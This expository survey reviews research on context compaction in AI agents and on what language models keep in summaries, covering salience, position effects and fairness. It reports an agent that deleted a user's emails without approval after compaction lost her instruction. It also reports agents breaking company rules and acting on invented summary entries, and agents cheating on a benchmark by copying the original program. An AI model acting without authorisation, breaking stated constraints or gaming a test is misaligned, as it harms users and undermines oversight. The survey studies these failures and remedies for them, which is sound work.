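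Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *KVMEM* to argue that no lossy summary can guarantee an agent everything it will need. The argument shows that there is some question the summary can't answer, but not that anyone will ask it. Real facts are also seldom independent. In the weather report, for example, a typhoon implied heavy rain. A short summary can therefore answer more questions than the count suggests.

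Tirmazi and colleagues proved a more general result by connecting compaction to a standard problem in computer science. In that problem, Alice sends Bob one message about her data, and Bob must use it to answer a question that Alice hasn't seen. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen level is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do the same. This holds for the average error over a known mix of questions and for the worst-case error. Computer scientists already know the required message length for many types of question, so developers can look up how long a summary would have to be for those types.

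In one example, an agent lists the outside packages a program uses, and the user later asks whether any are on a list of packages with known security flaws. The user's list could name any package, so the summary has to specify the whole set. If the program uses N packages out of U possible ones, this takes at least N × log₂(U/N) bits. For 1,024 packages out of about a million (2²⁰), the minimum is 10,240 bits. Writing out a 20-bit number for each package takes 20,480 bits, so even a perfect summary would be at least half as long as the full list.

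They also showed that copying can take more space than rewriting. Suppose there are 16 possible items, each with a 4-bit name, and the summary has to show exactly which of them are in the history. A summary that copies the names needs 64 bits in the worst case, while a checklist with a yes or no for each item needs only 16.

The theorem covers a single round of compaction, and it doesn't guarantee that a language model can write or read the shortest possible summary. Tirmazi and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's compaction service. They gave it 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a particular item was among them. Even with this advance notice, the answers based on its summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact table that computer scientists have used for this job since 1970, made far fewer errors in the same space.

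### Keeping what the current question needs

An agent is already working on a question when software compacts its history, so one use of the summary is known. An obvious policy is to keep what helps answer that question. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this policy in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, using texts that each came with several questions.

One example, chosen to illustrate the risk, uses a seven-sentence paragraph about the early life of the poet Pushkin. The first question was whether Pushkin was a published and recognised author, and a model kept only the two sentences that answered it, about his first poem at fifteen and his early recognition. The later question was what was happening to Pushkin in 1820. The answer, a transfer away from the capital, was in a sentence the model had deleted. The model gave the correct answer a probability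 of 0.99 after reading the full paragraph and zero after reading the two remaining sentences. When five sentences were deleted at random instead, the sentence containing the answer happened to remain.

In 300 such paragraphs cut to a quarter of their length, choosing which sentences to keep based on the current question raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points compared with random deletion. On later questions, the difference was −0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This average combines a gain of 4.3 points on later questions that relied on some of the same sentences as the current one with a loss of 2.9 points on those that didn't.

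The result doesn't hold for every kind of text. In articles about clinical trials, keeping the evidence for one claim also helped with unrelated claims. In recorded agent sessions, where later steps needed exact identifiers, selecting for the current question beat random deletion. LLMLingua-2, a program that ignores the question and deletes less informative words throughout the text, beat random deletion by 12.5 points on later questions about the paragraphs but showed no detectable gain on the agent sessions. All of these methods delete parts of a text and leave the rest unchanged, so the results may not apply to summaries that reword the text.

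### Instructions that disappear

Many users give agents standing instructions, such as to ask for approval before sending anything. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox after losing such an instruction. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that her inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

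Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported for Fortune that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but Windows Central put the loss at hundreds of emails. The explanation comes from Yue, who wasn't sure it was complete. She had removed all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

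Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a similar inbox task, told it not to act until instructed, and let it compact its history after 100,000 tokens. They then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. One of the faulty summaries described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

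Wang and colleagues call instructions of this kind side constraints. A side constraint limits how an agent may pursue a goal without changing the goal, and it applies until the user withdraws it. The team inserted 15 side constraints into chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions of about 100,000 tokens, then tested how many survived various methods of compaction. On average, 17% survived. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. In 126 cases where the constraint was already part of a real software request, no method kept more than 28.6%.

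Constraints survived much more often in shorter histories, with up to about 90% surviving in tool-using sessions of 10,000 tokens. Those near the end of the history usually survived more often than those at the start. With one summarizer, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate from 24% to 38%. None of these factors made survival reliable in long sessions.

The counting argument can't explain these losses, because a ten-word instruction easily fits in a summary of several hundred words. Wang and colleagues point out that summarizers prioritize whatever helps continue the task, such as objectives, current progress and next steps.

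Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern with company rules. In one of nine tasks, a rule forbids emails to anyone outside the company, and the user later asks the agent to email an outside lawyer. With the full history, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of runs. When no rule had been given, they took the same actions in 47% of runs. Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, which made omissions more likely. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88%.

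The choice of summarizer mattered more than the choice of agent. An agent running the model GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 1 of 15 runs when GLM-5.1 had also written the summary, and in 8 of 15 when a DeepSeek model had written it. These samples are small, but violations rose to 60% when Chen deleted the rule from a GLM-5.1 summary by hand, and fell to zero when Chen put it back. The summary mattered most for rules specific to a company, such as a spending limit, which a model can't learn in training. It made little difference for rules against things that models already refuse to do, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

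A summary can also add instructions that nobody gave. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent software uses for compaction and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. They then examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw's compaction prompt. As many as 68% of the items listed as remaining work had no basis in the results of the agent's actions or in the previous summary. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a plan to send the whole list, and the agent sent titles that the friend hadn't asked for. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary.

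### Why benchmark scores can stay the same

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that agents often do no worse at long tasks, despite how much compaction loses. They had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild software from scratch and train small language models, and varied how often compaction happened by moving the threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models they tested averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two or fewer at the highest.

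The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers but stayed about the same on the software task. The results for training language models varied too much to support a conclusion.

Yet the summaries were losing rules throughout. The software task had three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Each summary is based on the one before it, so a rule left out of one can't be recovered in the next. The compaction prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely,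 with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries missing an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6's missing 0.51.

Both findings can be true because, after compaction, an agent can get information from its files on disk as well as from the summary. It can reopen its code, notes and test results to see what it has built and what remains. But the rules were only in the user's first message, which the summary replaced. The scores also didn't depend on following the rules. On the software task, the score is the share of tests that the finished program passes, and an agent that copied the original would probably pass more of them.

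Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Unlike a finished feature, an instruction not to touch a file leaves no evidence in the code.

In these sessions, 81% of all instructions survived, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' study, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested only constraints, mostly with small or openly available models, while the largest group of instructions in the real sessions was about what to build. Newer models may also write better summaries. Salle and colleagues raise this possibility but couldn't separate it from other explanations.

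Neither part of Salle and colleagues' study shows how much harm the missing rules did. The agents that cheated on the software task had started cheating before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't have been the original cause. In the real sessions, the researchers checked the summaries but not what the agents did next.

### Longer memory, saved histories and protected instructions

One remedy is to wait until the agent needs old text before choosing which parts to use. Chai and colleagues built a system called KVMem that stores the key and value vectors a model has already computed for old text in ordinary memory and on disk. At each step, it loads the blocks that best match what the agent is doing. On a set of long programming tasks, the agent succeeded 48.4% of the time with KVMem and 43.8% with compaction alone. The store can hold several times more than the model's context window,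 but when it fills up, the system goes back to summarising the oldest text. The figures measure task success, and don't show whether the system would load a standing instruction when it applies.

A version that uses fewer resources is to save the full history to a file and mention the file in the summary. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts from theory that errors should grow at an increasing rate with repeated summaries, but stay level if the agent can retrieve the original. Salle and colleagues tried this and found no improvement in scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Agents in these tests could already recover most of what they needed from their own files, so there may have been little left to gain. Missing rules are also harder to recover this way, because the agent has to search the file to find them, and a summary that omits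 a rule gives it no reason to search.

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) replaces the summary with fixed priorities for deletion. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action as it goes. When space runs out, a simple program first deletes old actions whose results are already on disk. It deletes exploration only after removing the actions that depended on it, and it never deletes the user's messages. If it still can't free enough space, it reports the problem. One agent completed 89 tasks this way in a single session of 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions. However, a wrong label can lead the program to delete something the agent still needs, and frequent deletions can raise costs because the model has to process the altered history again.

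Another approach is to keep the summary and protect the instructions separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any side constraints onto a list, and attach the list to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints. In test questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54%, little better than chance, to 93% to 96%. Chen reattached the company rules after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Putting the rules in the system message, a block of instructions that the software leaves out of compaction, also prevented the problem in Chen's tests.

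Min and Chen's remedy targets invented instructions. After each compaction, a second model checks every entry in the summary against the results of the agent's actions and the previous summary, and deletes entries with no basis in either. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The second model can only delete entries, so it can't restore a constraint that is missing from the summary.

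Instructions are easy to protect because they are short and a program can recognise them before anyone knows when they will matter. Protecting them doesn't help with the security question about packages, where any item on a long list might turn out to be the important one. An agent also doesn't always follow an instruction it can see. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions.

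## What do language models treat as important?

When users don't specify what a summary is for, the model still has to leave something out, so its summaries reflect some default standard of importance. Researchers can study this default by asking for shorter and shorter summaries of the same source and recording what the model drops first.

### Shrinking a summary to see what stays

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarise each source in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model with less room drops the least important content first. To describe the content, they used questions that a summary might answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" Their method has four steps:

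1. GPT-4o reads summaries of different lengths and writes questions that they answer. The questions have to be general enough to fit most texts of the same kind.
2. A program groups questions that ask for the same thing, and the researchers merge overlapping groups by hand.
3. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each question from the full source and splits its answer into single claims.
4. Another program checks which of those claims each summary supports.

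The score of a question for one summary is then

answerability = (claims in the answer that the summary supports) / (all claims in the answer)

As an invented example, suppose the full answer to a question about side effects contains four claims: nausea was the most common, 12% of patients had it, one patient had liver damage, and two left the trial. A 50-word summary that supports only the first claim scores 1/4, and a 200-word summary that supports three of them scores 3/4. The question's score at each length is the average over all the sources that answer it. The most salient questions are those that even very short summaries answer.

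The sources were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 "related work" sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. The team chose unusual material because the models' training data probably contained few summaries of discussion sections. The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, and all date from 2024 or earlier.

Even 10-word summaries of the clinical trials did well at covering the subject of the study and the condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. The summaries didn't necessarily omit rare topics. For example, only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently.

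### How stable is the default?

When a model wrote all its summaries again, its ranking of the questions barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.98 between runs. That figure is less impressive given that summaries put together at random from the source scored 0.92 on the same test. Each question's score is an average over many sources, so chance differences between individual summaries probably cancel out.

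A stricter test is whether a model includes the same claims when it summarizes the same source twice. Agreement between runs was about 0.80 for the clinical trials and 0.75 for the other material, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Someone who asks for the same summary twice will get much the same kinds of information, but some of the facts will differ.

Trienes and colleagues also asked each model to rate the importance of every question from 1 to 5, but these ratings poorly predicted what the model's summaries would include or leave out. The correlation between the ratings and the content of the summaries averaged 0.33, and the highest, for GPT-4o-mini, was 0.56. The ratings were also much less stable than the summaries. GPT-4o's repeated ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with each other, but those of OLMo, a small open model, had a correlation of 0.20.

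### Physicians wanted the statistics

Eighteen experts rated the same questions, with three physicians rating those for the clinical trials and five people from the relevant field rating those for each of the other kinds of text. The models' behaviour correlated with the experts' ratings at an average of 0.24.

The clearest example is significant statistical results. All three physicians rated them 5 out of 5, and one commented that a report without them is lacking. The models rated them 4.0 when asked, but the results scored the equivalent of only 2.5 in the models' summaries. The study's implications and recommendations scored 4.6 in the summaries but 2.0 with the physicians, one of whom wrote that working out the implications was the reader's job. A physician who relied on these summaries would often learn what the researchers recommended without getting the figures needed to judge the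 recommendation.

The measure may exaggerate this gap. A full answer about statistical results can contain many separate figures, and a summary that gives only the main one supports a small share of that answer's claims. But this comparison used 200-word summaries, which have room for more than one figure.

An average of 0.24 suggests that models have a poor sense of importance, but it hides large differences between the four kinds of text:

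| Source | Experts with each other | Models' summaries with experts | Random summaries with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The astrophysicists agreed with the models slightly more than they agreed with each other, so we can learn little about the models from the low figure there. The average for meetings includes some weak models, and several of the stronger ones reached 0.51 to 0.59, almost as high as the agreement between experts. The clinical trials are the best evidence of a real mismatch, because the physicians agreed with each other moderately well and the models' summaries matched their ratings no better than random summaries did. However, that evidence comes from only three physicians and 21 questions. The experts also rated questions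 in the abstract and might have chosen differently if they had written the summaries themselves.

### People have never agreed on this either

Readers disagreed about what was important long before language models existed. Rath and colleagues found such disagreement in a 1961 experiment that Sparck Jones cited. A researcher who wants to score a program against human choices therefore has to decide whose choices to use.

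Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method as a solution in 2004. Several people summarise the same source, and annotators list the separate facts in their summaries. Each fact's weight is the number of people who included it. Suppose four people summarise the bus trial. All four mention that passenger numbers doubled, three mention the cost, and one mentions the drivers' rota, so the weights are 4, 3 and 1. A new summary with the passenger numbers and the rota scores 4 + 1 = 5. The best possible summary with two facts scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the new summary gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

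This method uses disagreement as information, and it can give two summaries with different content the same score. But each weight is still a count of votes, so if only one of the four people is a driver, the rota keeps its weight of 1 however much it matters to drivers.

*Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) finds that summaries of the same text vary more in which statements they keep than in which people and things they mention. It also tests how well features of a statement, such as how central it is to the structure of the text, predict whether it will be kept. Centrality was the strongest predictor, but the predictions were right only 73.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% for guessing that no statement would be kept.

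### Counting words instead of claims

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, measured importance with a much simpler unit, the single word. They had seven models summarise each source ten times, in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 words. The importance of a word is the share of those ten summaries that contain it:

importance = (summaries that contain the word) / 10

A word scores 1 if it appears in every summary, including the 10-word one, and 0.1 if it appears only in the longest. Seven models wrote 274,330 summaries of 3,000 news articles, 819 chat conversations and 100 French call-centre dialogues. Two of the models were from Meta's Llama family, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from DeepSeek.

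About half of the scored words got 0.1, and only 6 to 8% got 0.8 or more. Names and main events scored highest, supporting details were in the middle, and connecting words were mostly at the bottom. Exceptions included "in" for the news articles and "le" and "de" for the French dialogues, which all scored at least 0.9. These words probably stay in the summaries because sentences need them, which is a weakness of measuring importance by counting words.

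Zhou and colleagues then compared the models with three older methods: word frequency, the opening words of the text, and TextRank, a program that scores words by their links to other words. The models' rankings resembled each other and differed sharply from those of the older methods. Rankings based on human summaries fell in between. This fits the finding from the clinical trials that frequency alone doesn't explain what models keep.

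The team also tested whether the models' attention reflects which words are important. They added up the attention each source word received from the rest of the input before the model wrote anything, then compared the ten words with the most attention to the ten most important words. A score of 1 means the two lists match perfectly. For the smallest Llama model on the chats, 505 of the 512 attention heads scored at least 0.5, and one of the best scored 0.77. But 0.5 can't be a very demanding threshold if almost all the heads reached it, and a short chat has few words to choose from. On news articles the match was weak.

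Their other test gives stronger evidence. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the importance of words from the numbers that a model computes at each layer. The probe worked best on the middle and late layers. It scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than a probe trained on a copy of the model with random weights, so its score depended partly on what the model had learned. This means that a model's internal numbers contain information about which words the summary will keep before the model writes its first word. Larger models didn't consistently do better on this test.

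This doesn't prove that the model uses that information to choose. To find out, researchers would have to change the numbers and see whether the summary changes, which Zhou and colleagues leave for future work.

### Do models of one family resemble each other?

The two studies disagree about whether models cluster by family. Zhou and colleagues found that the Llama models are close to each other, as are the Qwen models, especially on news. Trienes and colleagues found isolated cases of this, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o on clinical trials, but no consistent pattern.

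Their measures could explain much of the difference. Trienes and colleagues would count "the service cost twice its budget" and "spending was double the plan" as the same claim, while Zhou and colleagues would count almost entirely different words. Their word comparison even includes words that never occur in the source, as long as some model used them in a summary. Models from one family are trained similarly and probably phrase things similarly, so they would look alike on a count of words even if the facts they chose were no more alike than those chosen by two unrelated models.

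The choice of sources may matter too. The news articles and chats come from two collections that developers often use to train models to summarise, whereas Trienes and colleagues avoided familiar tasks. If a company trained all its models on the same examples, their summaries would be most alike on texts like those. Zhou and colleagues also had only two families with more than one model, and they based their conclusion on a map of average distances rather than a statistical test. Running both measures on the same summaries would settle the question. Until then, the safer conclusion is that models of one family share wording, but it is unclear whether they share priorities.

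Both studies found that models from different companies have a lot in common. Trienes and colleagues also found that newer and larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the defaults were converging.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) applied the shrinking test to eight newer models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The models answered 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, using what they had learned in training instead of a source. For each question, the researchers had a list of arguments on both sides, mostly written by a professional debater. They checked which of these arguments the models still made when the limit fell from 200 words to 50.

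Only 13 to 22% of the arguments appeared reliably at every length, and 26 to 35% never appeared. In all eight models, arguments for socially libertarian and economically left-wing positions appeared under short length limits more often than opposing arguments. The economic result is weaker because it comes from nine questions, and for Grok 4 it was too small to distinguish from random variation. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured emphasis and didn't judge whether the arguments were sound, so the result doesn't show that this shared default is wrong.

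### Does it matter where a fact stands?

A model may also include a fact in a summary because of where the fact appears in the input. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the start or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle".

Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in summaries, using six models of that period and ten collections of texts. They matched each summary to the source sentences it most resembled, and found that the first and last tenths of the input supplied far more than their share of the matches. The models also relied on the opening of the source more heavily than human writers did. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because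 the models had context windows of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and many of the longer sources didn't fit.

A preference for early text can be appropriate. Journalists put the main facts first, so a good summary of a news article will draw heavily on its opening. Zhou and colleagues found the strongest preference for early words in news and a more even spread in casual chats, which would be expected if the models were selecting text for its content. To separate the effects of position and content, an experimenter has to move the same content to different places in the text.

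Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether the order of news articles about abortion affects a model's summary of them. Ma assembled 40 sets of three articles, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Ma gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each set in all six possible orders and asked it each time to write a neutral overview that represented all sides fairly. Ma then measured how similar each overview was to each article.

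An article's BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, was 0.02 to 0.04 higher when the article came first than when it came second or third. Scores did not differ between second and third place. Position explained about 4 to 7% of the variation in the scores. It had no significant effect on two other measures, one of shared wording and one of whether the article supports the overview's sentences.

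Ma suggests that the overview adopts the vocabulary and line of argument of the first article. If that is right, the order changed the framing more than the selection of facts. But the two measures that showed no effect may have been too insensitive to detect one, because the overviews were short and reworded everything. The study covers one model and one topic, so it is good evidence that order can matter but weak evidence of how much. An order effect is a bigger problem when each input comes from a different person, as in parliamentary debates and public deliberations.

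### Position effects in newer models

Newer models are much better at finding a fact wherever it is. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and moved that document to five different places. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The gap was sometimes larger in other languages. For DeepSeek-V4, it was 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic. In a separate multiple-choice test, the order of the options had almost no effect on models that reason at length before they answer.

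These results don't settle whether position affects what a model includes in a summary. A model that reads carefully will find the right answer to a question wherever it appears in the source. But many different summaries of the same source are acceptable, so a model could find every fact and still favor those from one part of it.

Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested summaries directly in *Attention Flows*. Nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarized 150 novels averaging about 147,000 tokens. A program matched every sentence of each summary to the chapters it described, and the researchers compared the result with Wikipedia's plot summaries.

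Summaries written by people covered novels fairly evenly, while those by most of the models favoured the ending. On a scale from 0 at the start of the book to 1 at the end, the average position described by a sentence was 0.54 in Wikipedia summaries and 0.57 in those by both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small, but much of it came from a spike in sentences about the last part of the book. The larger models still covered most of each novel. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% of chapters, compared with 22% for the human summaries, while the smallest models skipped more than 40%.

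The researchers also asked for summaries based on only the title and author, so that the models had to rely on what they remembered from training. The tilt towards the ending almost disappeared, so something about reading the full text produces it. The tilt was also stronger in larger models. But shuffling a novel's chapters would ruin it, so the study can't show whether the models favour endings because they come last or because the plot resolves there. The matching program also made mistakes, scoring about 80 out of 100 against human matches.

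Ma found a preference for the first article, while Hicke and colleagues found one for the last chapters. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the preferred position depends on the model, the task and the length of the input, with later material dominating when inputs are longer. The two results may therefore be compatible, since three news articles are a much shorter input than a novel. Because the preferred position varies, advice such as "put the important part first" won't always work.

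### Where could the default come from?

The default has to come mostly from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people like.

Language models may have learned what to treat as important from the conventions of abstracts, headlines and plot summaries, which are common in pre-training text. An abstract usually names its subject before it gives any statistics, and the models' shortest summaries also put the subject ahead of statistics. This explanation is plausible, but the similarity alone can't confirm it, because a sensible writer who had never seen an abstract might also start with the subject.

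Ravaut and colleagues give more direct evidence. They found that base models, which have only been pre-trained, had an even stronger position bias than the finished versions, so at least some of the bias in those older models must have existed before instruction training. They also found that on XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, Flan-UL2 drew on the same parts of the source as human writers did, while the other models relied much more on the opening. They credit Flan-UL2's instruction training and note that popular instruction-training sets include XSum. If they are right, examples of a particular style of summary can teach a model which parts of a source to use, though a comparison between different models can't rule out other causes.

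Post-training could shape the default through people's ratings. The best-known early example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI. People compared two summaries of the same post and chose the better one. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to give each summary a score r that predicts these choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

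If A scores one point more than B, for example, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained the summarizer to write summaries with high scores. This training can teach the summarizer any consistent preference the raters have, including a preference for certain content. If raters without medical training found recommendations more helpful than p-values, the reward model would learn to score recommendations higher, and the summarizer would learn to include them.

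That would explain the mismatch with the physicians, but it is only a hypothesis. Stiennon and colleagues showed that ratings can change how a model summarises, but not that ratings produced the priorities Trienes and colleagues measured years later in other models.

Comparing the same model before and after post-training separates the two stages better. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, did this for eight families of open models. They asked for the best solution to climate change in 64 wordings, collected 50 answers to each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. They then used a statistical model to estimate how post-training changed the frequency of each topic, separately from the effects of model family and question wording. They found that the narrowing of models' answers affects which solutions are presented, and that a model trained specially for climate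 questions could help preserve a broader range. In their review of earlier work, they also identify post-training as the most consistent cause of this narrowing.

But the models in that study chose topics from memory, and choosing facts from a source may work differently. To make the same comparison for summaries, researchers could train one copy of a base model on physicians' ratings and another on the general public's, then run the shrinking test on both. If the first copy kept the statistics and the second kept the recommendations, that would show raters' preferences can set the default. Trienes and colleagues list how salience emerges during training as a question for future research.

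## When is a selective summary a biased one?

Every summary leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't make a summary biased. Steen and Markert (2023) proposed in *Bias in News Summarization* that a summary should reflect its source, including any slant, without adding to that slant. By this standard, a summary of a report on a men's football match can mention only men. A model would be biased if it regularly mentioned men and skipped women who mattered just as much to the story.

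Steen and Markert also considered a stricter standard, under which all groups must appear equally often. They rejected it because the model would then have to correct its sources, which conflicts with faithfulness. They don't claim that their choice suits every use.

### Omission, invention and framing

Inclusion bias, in Steen and Markert's sense, means that a person's group affects their chance of appearing in the summary. The measure uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

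inclusion bias = (odds for the group mentioned more often / odds for the other group) − 1

Suppose a model's summaries mention 60% of the men in its sources and 50% of the women. The odds of being mentioned are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for men and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for women, so the model scores 0.5, whereas an unbiased model would score 0.

A model shows hallucination bias when the people it adds without support from the source come from one group more than another. With two groups, the score is the distance from an even split, up to a maximum of 0.5. For example, if 80% of the added people are men, the score is 0.3.

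Representation bias is any difference between summaries of similar content about different groups. It includes differences in framing, as when a model calls a manager firm in one summary and harsh in another, depending on the manager's gender. To detect it, a program replaces names and pronouns with neutral ones and then predicts from each summary which group the source was about. The score is 0 if the predictions are no better than chance and 1 if they are always right. A high score shows that the summaries differ, but someone has to read them to find out whether the difference is harmful.

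### A skewed source can look like a skewed model

Steen and Markert mainly warn about imbalance in the source articles. In CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, two collections of news articles that researchers often use, 62% and 74% of the words that indicate gender were male, respectively. Articles with more male words were more likely to be about sport, and those with more female words were more likely to be about family. A model that tends to select content about sport would therefore mention more men even if gender had no effect on its selection.

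To show how badly this can mislead, they wrote simple programs whose biases they knew in advance. One picked three sentences at random. Another picked six random sentences from sports articles but only one from family articles. A third was deliberately sexist, and chose the sentences with the most male words from sports articles and the most female words from family articles. These are their inclusion scores on CNN/Daily Mail, where 0 means no bias, based on counts of gendered words:

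| Program | Compared with an even split | Compared with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Prefers sport | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Sexist | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The sexist program looks almost perfect when its summaries are measured against an even split of women and men, because it added women to its summaries of family articles and the sports articles had few women to leave out. When summaries are compared with their sources instead, the random program no longer looks biased, but the program that prefers sport still looks worse than the sexist one.

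An editor could still reasonably object to the preference for sport, because the summaries would tell readers about fewer women. The remedy would be to change how the program treats topics rather than how it treats gender.

### Changing only the names

A swap test separates the model's effect from that of its sources by changing only the group that people in the text belong to. Steen and Markert used 683 news articles in which linguists had marked every mention of each person. A program made 20 versions of each article by changing first names, pronouns and titles. In the test for inclusion bias, it made a random half of the people in each version male and the other half female. The same person is a man in some versions and a woman in others, so a consistent difference in how often summaries mention men and women must come from the changed words. In the test for representation bias, everyone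 in a version had the same gender.

Seven models, the newest from the Llama 2 family, showed little or no inclusion bias in this test, though the people they added were mostly men. A score near zero could also mean that the test is too weak to detect bias. To rule this out, Steen and Markert told one of the Llama 2 models to focus on women, and its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71.

The method has limits. Changing a famous politician's first name makes an article historically wrong, and models sometimes put the original name back. The articles were also single news stories, whose opening sentences often make an adequate summary, so bias might still appear in harder tasks. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) applied the distinction between inclusion and hallucination bias to debates with many speakers and found unequal treatment.

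Swap tests work for names because a man and a woman can play the same part in a story. Supporters and opponents of a plan make different arguments, so an experimenter can't switch an opinion to the other side without changing its content. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) recounts how research on fair summaries began mostly with social groups and has since moved towards opinions. To judge whether a summary of opinions is fair, someone has to decide how much space each one deserves.

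### One consultation, three fair summaries

Suppose a council asks residents about a planned cycle lane and gets 100 responses. Eighty support it, all because it would make cycling safer. Fifteen oppose it, five because shops would lose parking, five because buses would be slower, and five because of the cost. The last five say that passengers would have to cross the lane to reach the bus stop, which would be dangerous for blind people. The official summarizing the responses has room for five points.

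| Rule | Support | Oppose | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Near-equal shares for the groups | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One point for each distinct argument | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Dividing the points by headcount suits a councillor who wants to know how popular the lane is, but the exact shares are 4, 0.75 and 0.25 points, so the hazard's share rounds to zero. Near-equal shares suit someone planning a public meeting where each group will have time to speak. One point for each argument suits the engineer who has to revise the design, because the engineer needs to hear about every problem once and learns nothing more from repeated mentions of safety.

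No summary can follow all three rules, since supporters would need four points, two points and one point at the same time. A longer summary can fix the omission, but the rules still give different shares. With twenty points, headcount gives 16, 3 and 1, which is enough to include every argument, while near-equal shares give 7, 7 and 6.

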